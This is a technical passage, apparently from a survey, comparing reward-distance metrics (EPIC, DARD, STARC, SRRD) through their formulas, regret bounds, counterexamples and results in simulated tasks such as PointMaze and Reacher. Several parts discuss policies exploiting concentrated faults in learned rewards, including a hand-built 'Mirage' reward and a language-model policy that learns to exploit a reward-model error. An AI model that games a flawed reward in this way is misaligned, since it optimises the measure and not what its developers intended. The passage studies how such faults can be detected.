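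Canonicalisation can also reveal a similarity that doesn't come from shaping. Compare the original reward with one that gives 1 for the return trip, 2→1, and 0 for every other transition. Compared transition by transition, the two rewards have a correlation of −1/3 and a distance of 0.82, but their EPIC distance is only 0.10. An agent has to go back to state 1 before it can repeat the trip 1→2, so collecting one reward repeatedly means collecting the other almost as often.

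Gleave and colleagues prove a bound on the regret. Let K be a number such that K times the coverage distribution is at least as large as the probability of every transition at every time step, both for the policy that is optimal under the true reward R and for the one that is optimal under the learned reward. Then

regret ≤ 16 · K · ‖R‖₂ · D_EPIC / (1 − γ)

where ‖R‖₂ measures the overall size of the true reward. K has the same role here as the coverage coefficient has in the bounds for a test error. With uniform coverage it can be as large as the number of transitions, that is, states × actions × states. For 100 states and 4 actions that is 40,000, and with γ = 0.99 the multiplier becomes 16 × 40,000 × 100 = 6.4 × 10⁷.

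Suppose that the rewards lie between 0 and 1, so that no return exceeds 100, and that ‖R‖₂ is 1. The bound is then informative only if the EPIC distance is below 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, which requires a correlation within about 5 × 10⁻¹² of 1, closer than anyone will measure. The theorem shows that regret goes to zero as the EPIC distance does, in any environment that the coverage distribution covers, but it's no use for certifying a particular reward.

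A tester can shrink K by leaving out transitions that never happen. If each action leads to a single next state, only 400 of the 40,000 transitions are possible, and uniform coverage of those 400 reduces the multiplier to 640,000. Gleave and colleagues therefore recommend broad coverage of *plausible* transitions. But Skalse and colleagues point out that some of EPIC's theoretical results fail when the coverage distribution differs from the one used for canonicalisation. Canonicalisation draws S and S′ independently, so it still requires rewards for impossible transitions.

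### DARD and the impossible transitions

If a robot moves one cell left or right at each step in a corridor of ten cells, only 18 of the 100 ordered pairs of cells are possible moves, but EPIC averages over all 100. A hand-written reward may well have a sensible value for a jump from cell 1 to cell 9, but a neural network trained on the robot's real movements was never trained on such a jump, so its output there is arbitrary. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a home robot that teleports across a room.

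Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) draws next states from a model of the environment, which may itself be learned:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

S′ is now a state that can follow s, and S″ is a state that can follow s′. Shaping still cancels because each potential is added once and subtracted once. The comparison then uses the Pearson distance, as in EPIC.

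The last term can include moves the robot can't make. When the robot goes from cell 4 to cell 5, S′ is cell 3 or 5 and S″ is cell 4 or 6. Of the four resulting jumps, only the one from 3 to 6 is impossible. Wulfe and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that such transitions are much closer to real ones than EPIC's are, and that learned rewards turned out to be fairly insensitive to them.

DARD assumes that the dynamics stay much the same between training and use. EPIC deliberately evaluates transitions that are impossible in the training environment, because they may be possible in the next one. Wulfe and colleagues acknowledge that two rewards that agree on every possible transition but differ elsewhere "could justifiably be regarded as different".

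Both sides have a point, because the learned reward's values for impossible transitions are used in two ways. If someone later removes a wall, the arbitrary value for walking through the gap is a real fault, because a policy will be optimised against it. But EPIC's averages also carry that value into the canonical form of ordinary moves, where it is only noise. A formula derived by Gleave and colleagues implies that, in a grid with 100 states and 4 actions, an error of λ at one transition shifts the canonical values elsewhere by at most about λ/400. That shift is small, but if each action has one outcome, 99% of the transitions in the averages are impossible, and a neural network could be wrong about all of them.

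### STARC

Neither EPIC nor DARD removes S′-redistribution, the shifting of reward among the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. Skalse and colleagues build a family of distances that does. They call it STARC, for Standardised Reward Comparison, and a member of the family has three parts:

- a *canonicalisation* c, which is linear, changes a reward only by shaping and S′-redistribution, and gives two rewards the same result exactly when they differ in no other way;
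- a *normalisation*, which divides c(R) by its size under some norm, unless c(R) is zero everywhere;
- a *distance* between the two normalised results, which can be an ordinary Euclidean one.

The most practical canonicalisation is Value-Adjusted Levelling (VAL). The tester fixes any policy π, such as one that acts at random, and works out V^π(s), its expected future reward from each state under R. Then

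c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V^π(s) + γV^π(S′)]

with S′ drawn from the environment's real dynamics. In words, this is how much better it is to take action a once and then follow π than to follow π from the start. Averaging over S′ removes redistribution, and V^π acts as the potential that removes shaping.

In the two-state world, a policy that picks its next state at random has values of 2.75 in state 1 and 2.25 in state 2. The canonical value of 1→2 is then 1 − 2.75 + 0.9 × 2.25 = 0.275. This and the other three canonical values match EPIC's, because EPIC's averages are the potential that a value function would supply in a world where every action moves the agent to a random state drawn from D_S. EPIC is therefore independent of the real dynamics because it uses these invented ones instead.

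Skalse and colleagues hold a distance d to two standards, and both refer to the *range* of a reward, the gap between the returns of the best and the worst policy. A distance is *sound* if there is a constant U such that, whenever the learned reward rates π₂ at least as highly as π₁,

J_R(π₁) − J_R(π₂) ≤ U · (range of R) · d

It is *complete* if there is a positive constant L such that, for some pair of policies, again with π₂ rated at least as highly as π₁, switching from π₁ to π₂ loses at least L · (range of R) · d. The definition also has a condition for rewards under which all policies are equal. Soundness makes a small distance sufficient for low regret, and completeness makes it necessary. Every STARC metric has both properties.

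### The angle between two rewards

If we write a policy's occupancy measure and the reward as vectors, the policy's value is their dot product. The occupancy measures of all possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and the reward vector points toward policies with higher value. Any component of the reward at right angles to the whole solid adds the same amount to every policy's value, so STARC metrics ignore it. Skalse and colleagues show that every STARC metric is equivalent, up to constant factors, to the angle between two reward vectors after this component is removed from each.

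The junction with destinations A, B and C makes a solid small enough to draw. It is a triangle with one corner for each destination, and a policy that mixes destinations is a point inside it. Dropping the irrelevant part of a reward here means subtracting the average, so the true rewards of 10, 8 and 0 become 4, 2 and −6. The other rewards in the table are learned ones:

| Learned reward for A, B, C | Angle to the true reward | Regret of its best policy, as share of range | Worst regret over all pairs of policies, as share of range |
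|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 4, 0 | 0° | 0% | 0% |
| 4, 8, 0 | 41° | 20% | 60% |
| 10, 0, 8 | 98° | 0% | 96% |
| 10, 8, 12 | 139° | 100% | 100% |

The reward 10, 0, 8 passes the rollout method's check as long as A is open. Even then, the angle shows that the reward is wrong, because it depends on how the reward ranks all policies, including those that nobody would train.

That is also a reason to think the standard is too strict. Under the learned reward 4, 8, 0, the best policy goes to B and loses only 20% of the range. The 60% comes from comparing A with a coin flip between B and C. A and the coin flip both have a return of 40 under the learned reward, but their true returns are 100 and 40. No competent training run would end with the coin flip, although a run that stopped early might. Skalse and colleagues call their definition of regret "fairly strong" and suggest looking for weaker criteria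 that would allow more permissive distances.

### What the uniqueness result does not fix

Suppose d₁ and d₂ are both sound and complete. Because d₁ is complete, L₁·d₁ is at most the worst regret (as a share of the range). Because d₂ is sound, the worst regret is at most U₂·d₂. So d₁ is at most (U₂/L₁)·d₂, and swapping d₁ and d₂ gives the reverse bound. Any two such distances are therefore equal up to constant factors, which is called *bilipschitz equivalence*. Skalse and colleagues conclude that no one should expect to improve on STARC substantially.

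The constants can be very large, though. Suppose no policy can spend more than one step in a million in a particular room. Two rewards agree about the choices inside the room, which are worth 1 or −1, and disagree about those outside, which are worth a millionth or minus a millionth. The room dominates an unweighted norm, so the distance between the rewards is about two millionths. But the choices inside and outside affect returns equally, because the smaller rewards outside are received about a million times as often. The policy that is best under the wrong reward therefore loses half the range of returns, and U must be at least 250,000.

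This is the coverage coefficient under another name. Changing the norm can reduce the constant without affecting soundness or completeness, and in Skalse and colleagues' experiments the choice of norm affected how well a distance tracked regret. Uniqueness up to a constant is a theorem about limits, so it leaves most of the practical question open.

### Why EPIC is not sound and DARD is not complete

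A room has two lamps, one of them lit, and at each step a coin toss decides which is lit next. The agent presses a green or a red button, but neither affects the lamps. Two reward functions, Green and Red, both give 100 if the same lamp stays lit and −100 if the other lamp is lit next. Green also adds 1 for pressing the green button and −1 for the red one, while Red does the opposite.

No policy can influence the lamps, so the payments of ±100 average to zero under every policy. Only the button matters, and its rewards under Green and Red are opposite. With uniform distributions, EPIC's canonicalisation leaves both rewards unchanged. Their correlation is 9,999/10,001 and their EPIC distance is 0.01, but the best policy under Red is the worst possible under Green. Raising the lamp payments to ±10,000 lowers the distance to 0.0001, while the regret is still the entire range. So EPIC is not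 sound for any constant U. Skalse and colleagues prove this for every environment and for all distances built like EPIC, using the same method of adding a large shared component that no policy can affect to two opposite rewards.

EPIC's own theorem still holds because it measures regret relative to ‖R‖₂, the size of the reward, which includes the lamp payments. With γ = 0.9 and a randomly chosen starting lamp, K is 2, ‖R‖₂ is about 100 and the bound is 16 × 2 × 100 × 10 × 0.01 = 320, while the actual regret is 20. When the lamp payments grow a hundredfold, the distance shrinks a hundredfold and ‖R‖₂ grows a hundredfold, so the bound stays at 320. This bound is correct but useless, since no policy in this room can lose more than 20. Skalse and colleagues argue that regret should be measured relative to the range instead, because what matters is how much reward one might lose as a share of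 the reward available. They also extend EPIC's theorem from optimal policies to any pair of policies, with one constant that works for all dynamics.

VAL averages over the coin toss, which removes the lamp's contribution to each reward and leaves two exactly opposite rewards, at the largest possible distance. For this room that is clearly right. But suppose an electrician connects the buttons to the lamps, so that the green button keeps the same lamp lit and the red button switches to the other. Now Green gives 101 for pressing the green button and Red gives 99, both rewards have the same best policy, and EPIC's distance of 0.01 was the better prediction. Skalse and colleagues reply that a tester can compute the distance with the dynamics of the environment in which the reward will be used, which works if the tester knows that the buttons will be connected.

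EPIC is not complete either. Suppose one reward gives 1 if an action in state 1 keeps the agent there and 0.1 if it leads to state 2, another swaps the two amounts, and both give 0 everywhere else. Whatever the odds of the two outcomes, each reward amounts to a fixed positive expected reward for choosing that action in state 1, so the two rank all policies alike in every environment, yet EPIC gives them a positive distance. Gleave and colleagues had already noted that EPIC puts no lower bound on regret and that no distance can do so for arbitrary environments, because if every action leads to a random state, all policies get the same return and regret is zero whatever the rewards.

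The counterexample for DARD is a loop of three states that the agent passes through in a fixed order, whichever of two actions it takes. Two reward functions are zero on the loop, but on the impossible transitions one rewards the first action and the other rewards the second. All policies are equal under both, but the DARD distance between them is positive. The example requires a coverage distribution that includes the impossible transitions, as in Skalse and colleagues' definition of DARD. Wulfe and colleagues allow any coverage distribution, so a tester can avoid this case by sampling only possible transitions. However, DARD doesn't remove differences due to S′-redistribution, so where outcomes are random it can still assign a positive distance to rewards that rank all policies the same way.

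Skalse and colleagues also object that the last term of DARD's formula depends on s and s′ together, while a potential depends on a single state. The transformed reward is therefore not a shaped version of the original and may not rank policies in the same way. They add that applying the formula twice can give a different result from applying it once. Wulfe and colleagues give no regret bound for DARD, and the STARC paper leaves open whether one exists.

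### SRRD and missing data

The distances above assume that the tester can look up the reward of any transition in their formulas. A neural network can provide a reward for any transition, though it may be unreliable, but a log of recorded rewards covers only the transitions that were recorded. In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) study the case where the data contain only a small share of the transitions, because there are few rollouts or because most moves are impossible in the environment.

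EPIC's sample-based version divides each sum of rewards by the number of transitions in complete data, even when some are missing. If the transition 2→1 is missing from the data in the two-state world, the original reward still gives 1→2 a canonical value of 0.275, because the missing reward was 0. For the shaped reward, the missing value was −5, so the canonical value of 1→2 becomes 1.4 and the two equivalent rewards no longer match. Nyanhongo and colleagues simulate this with eight states and random potentials. With complete data, the canonical value of one transition is the same in every simulation, as it should be. Its standard deviation grows to 2.84 when a third of the transitions are missing and to 7.36 when about 77% are.

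Their Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) combines DARD's local averages with an average over the entire sample, then adds four more terms to cancel the shaping this leaves behind:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S₁) − R(s, A, S₂) − γR(S₃, A, S₄) + γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) − γR(S₂, A, S₆) + γR(S₃, A, S₆) − γ²R(S₄, A, S₅)]

The six sets of states come from the data:

- S₁ follows s′, and S₅ follows S₁;
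- S₂ follows s (leaving out terminal states), and S₆ follows S₂;
- S₃ holds every state from which some sampled transition starts, and S₄ follows S₃.

The average over the sample leaves potentials of S₁, S₂, S₃ and S₄ uncancelled. Each of the four added terms removes one of them, and the new leftovers also cancel because S₅ is paired with S₅ and S₆ with S₆. Six of the eight terms pair states that follow one another in the data. The last two may pair states that never did, but they always include some pairs that did, because S₂ is part of S₃ and S₁ is part of S₄.

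Nyanhongo and colleagues support the design with a theorem about the shaping that remains when transitions are missing. With M the largest potential and Z the largest reward, the relative error is at most M/Z for EPIC, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/(3Z) for SRRD. This ranking comes only from the number of terms that survive in each formula. The proof uses the same worst-case leftover shaping, 2M, for all three and divides it by Z times the number of surviving terms, which is two for EPIC, three for DARD and six for SRRD. Nyanhongo and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is conservative and may not predict the order in practice. Their experiments, in which SRRD usually does best, are better evidence for it than the theorem.

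SRRD has the same regret bound as EPIC, but with 32 in place of 16. The proof assumes that S₃ and S₄ have the same distribution. This assumption fails in an environment with a beginning and an end, because S₃ lacks terminal states and S₄ lacks any starting state to which the agent never returns. The ten-state diagram that the paper uses to explain its six sets has both kinds of state.

Nyanhongo and colleagues object to using STARC with VAL because VAL needs a value function. Computing one means evaluating a policy, an iterative process that can take about as much computation as learning one. They find this "somewhat contradictory", since direct comparison is meant to avoid policy learning. The objection is fair for large environments, where the tester has to fit a neural network to the values of each reward. But evaluating a policy is still easier than optimising one, because the policy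 can be random and never changes, so the tester doesn't need to explore and can't get stuck at a poor policy. Accuracy may be the bigger worry, because errors in the value estimate add to the distance. In one of Skalse and colleagues' own tests, a reward and its shaped copy, whose true distance is 0, came out about 0.9 apart on a scale from 0 to 2.

SRRD also takes a lot of computation. With a batch of 100 transitions and another of 100 state–action pairs, EPIC needs on the order of 10,000 reward evaluations, while DARD and SRRD need about a million.

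### Where the distribution comes back in

Each of these distances still requires the tester to choose a state distribution, but moves that choice elsewhere.

The effect of D_S is clearest with EPIC. In the two-state world, let the true reward again be 1 for the move 1→2, and let the learned reward be 1 for every step that ends in state 2, including staying there. With half of D_S on each state, the EPIC distance between them is 0.67. With 90% on state 1 it is 0.18, and it tends to zero as state 2 becomes rarer in D_S. The two rewards differ only on staying in state 2, so a tester who rarely samples that state rarely sees the difference. The regret, however, does not depend on D_S. Starting from state 1, the best policy under the true reward goes back and forth and earns 5.26, while the best policy under the learned reward moves to state 2, stays there and earns 1, losing 81% of the achievable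 return.

| Distance | What the tester has to supply | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC | State and action distributions; coverage distribution | The averages in the canonical form; the weight of each transition in the correlation |
| DARD | Action distribution and model of the dynamics; coverage distribution | The same two things |
| STARC | Dynamics and starting states; a policy, for VAL; a norm | Which occupancy measures exist; the potential; the weight of each transition |
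| SRRD | Recorded transitions | The six sets of states, and the correlation |

No distance can avoid this, because how much a disagreement between two rewards matters depends on how often policies reach it, and a single number must already include an assumption about that. STARC's assumption is the least arbitrary, since it uses the worst case over all the policies that the dynamics permit. The dynamics then take the place of the state distribution, and changing them can reverse the result, as in the lamp example.

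The exact worst case is also impractical to compute in a large environment. Skalse and colleagues recommend estimating the norm and the distance from randomly drawn transitions. Like any test on sampled data, such an estimate can miss a rare fault. Gleave and colleagues say that any method that treats the reward as a black box, including EPIC and the rollout method, has predictive power only for the transitions visited in the test. If D_S and the coverage distribution both leave out a state, its reward has no effect on the EPIC distance.

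The tester can compute these distances without rollouts from the optimised policy. This is a major advantage when training is slow or dangerous, but the tester then has to guess which states the policy would have reached.

### The missing true reward, and language models

A reward distance compares two reward functions, but for a chatbot the true reward is unavailable. Human labels can't replace it because they record only which of two responses is better, and computing a correlation requires a number for each response.

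Gleave and colleagues suggest training a substitute for the true reward on a very large set of human data, establishing once that it lies within a distance ε of the true reward, and measuring all other rewards against it. By the triangle inequality, a learned reward at distance 0.05 from a substitute with ε = 0.1 is at most 0.15 from the true reward. With this substitute, the bound can't fall below 0.1, however good the learned reward is. Establishing ε also requires querying the true reward at least a limited number of times, which the substitute was supposed to avoid.

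Their other suggestion doesn't require knowing the true reward. A developer can train reward models by several methods or on several datasets, compute the distances between them and look for clusters, on the theory that a result reached in several ways is more likely to be right. Interpretability work on one member of a cluster would then provide some assurance about the others. This argument depends on the models being independent. If all of them learned from annotators who like long answers, they will cluster tightly because they share the same mistake.

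Nyanhongo and colleagues mention language-model rewards as future work and suggest that separate distances for bias, safety and reasoning might be more informative than a single one. The mathematics is simpler for single-turn chat, where no state follows the response. EPIC's averages make little sense there, because a randomly drawn next state would be an unrelated text. VAL still works well. The value of a prompt is the average reward of some policy's responses to it, so the canonical reward is a response's score minus that average. Suppose one reward model scores two responses to one prompt 5 and 4, and two responses to another prompt 1 and 0. A second model scores the same responses 1 and 0 for the first prompt, and 5 and 4 for the second. The raw scores have a correlation of −0.88, but subtracting each prompt's average makes the two sets of scores identical. This is the correct result,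 because both models rank the responses to each prompt in the same order.

The tester still has to decide which policy's responses to compute the distance on. The reward model in the earlier example is wrong about 1 response in 10,000, and ordinary responses are worth 0.5 or −0.5. Its distance from the true reward is 0.02 when computed on the starting policy's responses. If half the responses come from a policy that has learned to exploit the fault, the distance between the same two rewards is 0.82.

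## Simulated control: do reward distances predict the return of trained policies?

The EPIC, DARD, STARC and SRRD papers all test their distances in simulated environments, where the experimenters wrote the true reward. The experimenters can therefore compute the distance between the true reward and another reward, train a policy on the other reward, and check whether a large distance goes with a low true return. They can also repeat the comparison on different sets of transitions to see how much the result depends on which transitions they use.

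### A maze with a mirage

Gleave and colleagues used PointMaze, a task in which a point has to move around a wall to reach a goal. They learned the reward in four ways. They trained one network to predict the true reward of each transition (regression) and another on comparisons between five-step clips. The other two methods were versions of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which learns from expert demonstrations. One version learned a reward that depended only on the state, and the other learned a reward that depended on the state and the action. They computed every label from the true reward and used a policy trained on that reward as the expert, so the data contained no human error.

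They also built a fifth reward by hand, called Mirage, to make the distances fail to predict return. It equals the true reward except near one spot, where it is higher than at the goal.

The test transitions came from a random policy, from the expert, or from a mixture of the two. Gleave and colleagues trained nine policies from scratch on each reward, using PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They repeated the training in a second maze with the wall in a different place. In the table, EPIC distances are multiplied by 1,000, so they run from 0 to 1,000. Returns closer to zero are better.

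| Reward | Distance, random coverage | Distance, expert coverage | Distance, mixture | True return, original maze | True return, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | 35.8 | 33.7 | 26.1 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Preferences | 68.7 | 100 | 56.8 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state only | 572 | 520 | 404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 776 | 930 | 894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
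| Mirage | 17.0 | 0.05 | 397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

For the four learned rewards, EPIC distance predicts how well the trained policies do. The regression and preference rewards have distances of 100 or less, and their policies do about as well as policies trained on the true reward. Both AIRL rewards have distances above 400, and their policies fail. The order of the four distances is the same under all three kinds of coverage. The distances also predict which rewards fail in the changed maze, although Gleave and colleagues computed them only in the original one.

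Mirage, however, has a distance of only 0.05 from the true reward under expert coverage. The true reward's distance from itself is also 0.05, purely because of sampling error. Under random coverage, Mirage's distance is 17.0, lower than that of any learned reward. A developer who used either set of transitions to choose among the five rewards would pick Mirage and get a policy that scores −30.4 instead of about −5.5.

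The expert's rollouts miss the fault because the expert goes almost directly from the start to the goal, without passing near the mirage. The rollouts therefore contain practically no transitions on which Mirage and the true reward differ, and collecting more would hardly help, since they would follow the same route. The random policy covers more ground, but the mirage is far away and behind the wall, so few samples land near it. That probably explains why the 95% confidence interval around 17.0 is so wide, from 3.5 to 35.2.

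The mixture reveals the fault because it switches between the two policies within an episode. The chance of switching is 5% at each step, so each stretch lasts 20 steps on average. The expert stretches take the point around the wall, and the random stretches make it wander away from the goal. Pooling separate expert and random rollouts would not have this effect, because the mirage would appear in an equal pool about half as often as in the random rollouts alone.

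Even so, the mixture succeeded partly because of where the mirage was. It would have missed a spot that the two policies could not reach by taking turns. Training a policy on Mirage does not depend on those two policies reaching the spot, because the optimiser moves toward whatever Mirage rewards, and the trained policy's true return of −30.4 shows that something is wrong.

### Deliberately bad coverage

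Gleave and colleagues also computed the distances on four sets of transitions that no careful tester would choose:

- *shuffled*, which draws states, actions and next states independently from random rollouts;
- *noise*, which draws states and next states from a normal distribution;
- *jail*, which confines the random policy to a square 0.09 units wide, 0.5 units away from the goal;
- *wrong corner*, which uses a policy that goes to the corner opposite the goal.

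| Reward | Shuffled | Noise | Jail | Wrong corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 128 | 398 | 705 | 206 |
| Preferences | 147 | 433 | 463 | 349 |
| AIRL, state only | 573 | 541 | 713 | 710 |
| AIRL, state and action | 771 | 628 | 558 | 669 |
| Mirage | 42.4 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

According to the paper's text, EPIC's ranking of the learned rewards changes on one set, but the figures show changes on two. In the wrong corner, the two AIRL rewards swap places, which matters little because both are bad. In the jail, EPIC places the regression reward almost as far from the true reward as the worse of the two AIRL rewards, even though policies trained on the regression reward do nearly as well as possible. The jail is a small square, so the true reward probably varies very little inside it, and small errors can dominate the correlation.

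Mirage has the smallest distance in all four columns. This qualifies the paper's claim that EPIC is robust to the choice of coverage. The four learned rewards seem to have errors spread over much of the maze, so almost any sample of transitions contains some of them. Mirage's error is concentrated in one place, so its distance depends heavily on how often the coverage distribution samples that place. Rewards that a policy can exploit often have concentrated errors like this.

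The two baselines in the paper depend more heavily on coverage. Episode Return Correlation (ERC) correlates the returns of whole episodes, while Nearest Point in Equivalence Class (NPEC) searches for the closest equivalent version of a reward. NPEC puts the state-only AIRL reward 96 times as far from the true reward as the preference reward under random coverage, but only twice as far under expert coverage. The same ratio for ERC falls from 22 to about 1.5. Neither baseline detects Mirage in the expert's rollouts.

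### A reward that worked for only one policy

AIRL trains a policy and a reward together. A classifier learns to tell the expert's transitions from the policy's, the reward comes from the classifier, and the policy trains on that reward until its behaviour is hard to distinguish from the expert's. Training produces both a reward and a trained policy, called the *generator*.

The generators did well in the original maze, with true returns of −5.43 for the state-only version and −5.05 for the other. New policies trained from scratch on the finished rewards scored −27.3 and −30.7, respectively. A developer who judged either reward by the generator trained alongside it would have accepted the reward. The new policies scored this badly even though Gleave and colleagues had picked the best of five AIRL runs by true return, which should have favoured the method.

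They suggest that the rewards are reasonable on the transitions the generator makes, but not on those a new policy makes while learning. The idea is plausible, but the paper's own distances don't fit it well. A generator that performs as well as the expert presumably visits many of the same states, yet under expert coverage the AIRL rewards are at distances of 520 and 930 from the true reward. A distance of 930 corresponds to a correlation of −0.73, so on the expert's transitions the canonical form of that reward tends to be high where that of the true reward is low.

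At least two explanations could reconcile these results. A reward can keep a policy on a good path by penalising any departure from it, even if its values along the path correlate poorly with the true reward. The generator may also have learned from earlier versions of the reward, which changed throughout training. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. In either case, the generator's return was a poor measure of the reward's quality, and EPIC correctly indicated a problem with the reward under all three kinds of coverage.

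### Bouncing balls and a robot arm

PointMaze is an easy case for EPIC in one respect. Its true reward depends only on the current state and action, so, as Wulfe and colleagues point out, the learned rewards tend to ignore the next state. EPIC's impossible transitions therefore do little harm. Wulfe and colleagues tested DARD in two environments where they expected more trouble: Bouncing Balls, where an agent has to reach a goal without hitting randomly moving balls, and Reacher, where a simulated robot arm has to touch a target.

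They fitted one regression network to ordinary transitions and another to transitions with shuffled next states, the kind EPIC averages over. They trained a third network on preferences and wrote a "feasibility" reward by hand, which equals a shaped version of the true reward on possible transitions and random noise on impossible ones. The distances are again multiplied by 1,000, and higher returns are better.

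| Environment and reward | DARD, random | DARD, expert | EPIC, random | EPIC, expert | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balls: true reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9.61 |
| Balls: feasibility | 0 | 0 | 642 | 601 | 12.2 |
| Balls: regression, shuffled | 12.3 | 9.63 | 14.4 | 6.20 | 11.9 |
| Balls: regression | 28.4 | 12.7 | 690 | 613 | 12.0 |
| Balls: preferences | 110 | 60.0 | 697 | 650 | 10.8 |
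| Reacher: true reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Reacher: feasibility | 0 | 0 | 529 | 221 | 83.4 |
| Reacher: regression, shuffled | 30.9 | 130 | 27.3 | 60.8 | 80.4 |
| Reacher: regression | 49.7 | 184 | 182 | 175 | 82.3 |
| Reacher: preferences | 63.5 | 251 | 165 | 170 | 32.8 |

The clearest comparison is between the two regression rewards in Bouncing Balls, whose policies earn practically the same return. Under random coverage, however, their EPIC distances are 14.4 and 690. The main difference between the rewards is whether the network saw impossible transitions during training, so the larger distance reflects errors on those transitions rather than a worse policy. The setup exaggerates the problem, because Wulfe and colleagues chose input features that would make this network prone to such errors.

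In Reacher under random coverage, the EPIC distance to the true reward is smaller for the preference reward (165) than for the regression reward (182), although the policy trained on the regression reward scores higher (82.3 against 32.8). DARD ranks the two correctly, with distances of 63.5 for the preference reward and 49.7 for the regression reward, a gap of nearly five standard errors. EPIC's gap of 17 is only about one and a half standard errors, so it is fairer to conclude that EPIC did not distinguish the two rewards than that it reversed them.

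The size of DARD's distance is hard to interpret, however. In Reacher, the distance rises by 19 from the shuffled regression reward to the ordinary one, and the return does not fall. From the ordinary regression reward to the preference reward, the distance rises by only 14, equivalent to a drop in correlation from 0.995 to 0.992, but the return falls by 60%. The preference reward in Bouncing Balls has a larger distance, 110, yet its policy beats the one trained on the true reward. DARD ranks the learned rewards correctly within Reacher, but no single threshold would work for both environments, or even for both kinds of coverage.

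Wulfe and colleagues also ran DARD with an environment model learned from data, and the ranking did not change. In Reacher with expert coverage, though, the distances were too low, at 143 for the regression reward and 210 for the preference reward. The learned model overestimated how far the arm's tip moves, so it seldom predicted positions at the edge of the goal region, where the rewards are hardest to get right.

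To cover a wider range of rewards, they generated 128 random ones for Reacher by changing the weights on distance to the target, action size and reaching the goal. Small distances generally went with high returns, but much of this came from a single weight. When that weight was negative, the policy learned to avoid the target. Some rewards had a small DARD distance but a low return, because they gave so little guidance on the way to the goal that training had not succeeded by the time it stopped. Others had a large distance under random coverage but a high return. They put almost no penalty on large actions, so their policies moved quickly to the target, incurred the true penalty for a few steps and then stayed nearly still. This second group disappeared under expert coverage, because the expert mostly makes small movements near the target.

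### Where DARD fails

Wulfe and colleagues also ran DARD on PointMaze, where it did badly. It gave the regression reward a distance of 195 under random coverage and 480 under expert coverage, compared with 14.8 and 34.2 for EPIC. A policy trained on this reward still scored −8.02, which is worse than the −4.73 for the true reward but far better than the returns of about −30 that the failed rewards produced in the earlier experiment.

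DARD compares each transition with others that start nearby. In PointMaze a single step barely changes the reward, so subtracting the neighbours' rewards may leave little except the network's errors.

Suppose that rewards across a maze have a standard deviation of 0.3, rewards within one step of each other differ by about 0.01, and the learned reward has an independent error of 0.01 on each transition. Across the whole maze, the learned and true rewards have a correlation of 0.999 and a distance of 17 on the same scale. If only the local differences and the errors remain, the correlation falls to 0.71 and the distance rises to 383, even though the learned reward has not changed.

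Wulfe and colleagues checked this explanation by making each time step five times as long, so that neighbouring rewards differed more. DARD's distances fell to 16.3 and 47.5, much closer to EPIC's 6.34 and 25.4. Wulfe and colleagues had already lengthened Reacher's time step and added a bonus for reaching the goal for the same reason, so the Reacher results come from a version of the task that suits DARD. Many real robots have short time steps and smooth rewards, the conditions under which DARD is least reliable.

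### Thousands of random rewards

Skalse and colleagues used less realistic environments so that they could compare many rewards. They generated random environments with 32 states and 4 actions, drew several random rewards for each, and compared 49,152 pairs of rewards. For each pair, they computed the regret from using the best policy for one reward when the other is the true one, and the distance between the two rewards under 223 measures. Most of these measures were different combinations of canonicalisation, norm and distance.

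In its original form, EPIC had a correlation of 0.778 with regret, and DARD had 0.782. The STARC metric based on VAL reached 0.856 with the same norms. A straight-line fit on VAL would leave 27% of the variance in regret unexplained, compared with 39% for the other two. This is a solid improvement, but a reward with a small VAL distance can still have a high regret.

The choice of norm also mattered. Replacing the L₂ (Euclidean) norm with the L₁ norm, which sums absolute values, raised VAL's correlation to 0.873. EPIC's canonicalisation was more sensitive to the norm, and its correlation fell to 0.052 when Skalse and colleagues paired it with norms that depend only on the largest value. With the same norm and distance, VAL did better than EPIC's canonicalisation in 40 of 42 combinations.

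The design probably favours VAL. Actions in these environments have random outcomes, so VAL gains from removing S′-redistribution. That advantage largely disappears in a deterministic task such as Reacher. A simpler version of VAL that removes only shaping did about as well as the full version, as long as the norm gave little weight to unlikely transitions. Some of the benefit may therefore come from ignoring transitions that rarely or never happen rather than from the more complete canonicalisation.

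EPIC and DARD used uniform distributions over states and actions throughout, so the test doesn't show how they perform with expert or mixed coverage. The rewards were also random functions rather than learned ones. Errors in a learned reward depend on where its training data came from, but these rewards had no training data.

Skalse and colleagues also tried VAL in a continuous task, again Reacher, where they had to estimate it from samples. A shaped copy of the true reward had an estimated distance of 0.90 instead of 0. A reward with a second, less valuable target came out at 1.26, a random reward at 1.38 and the exact opposite of the true reward at 1.71. The order is right, but the estimates run from 0.90 to 1.71 when they should run from 0 to 2, probably because the method adds up absolute differences, which noise can only increase. A developer could use such estimates to rank several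 rewards, but could not tell from a result of 0.90 whether a reward was perfect. Skalse and colleagues trained no policies on these rewards, so this experiment does not test whether the distance predicts return.

### Recognising rewards from sparse data

Nyanhongo and colleagues' main experiments on SRRD tested something different. In the first, they took a reward and a shaped copy of it, recorded samples of each from random rollouts, and computed the distance between the samples. The correct distance is always zero. The environments were a 20-by-20 grid and a version of Bouncing Balls of the same size, and each comparison was averaged over 200 trials. The shaping was strong, one to five times as large as the reward.

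SRRD approached zero with fewer rollouts than EPIC or DARD. The gap was widest when the agent could move only to adjacent cells. Under this restriction, at most 1,600 of the grid's 640,000 combinations of state, action and next state can occur. EPIC did hardly better there than a correlation without canonicalisation.

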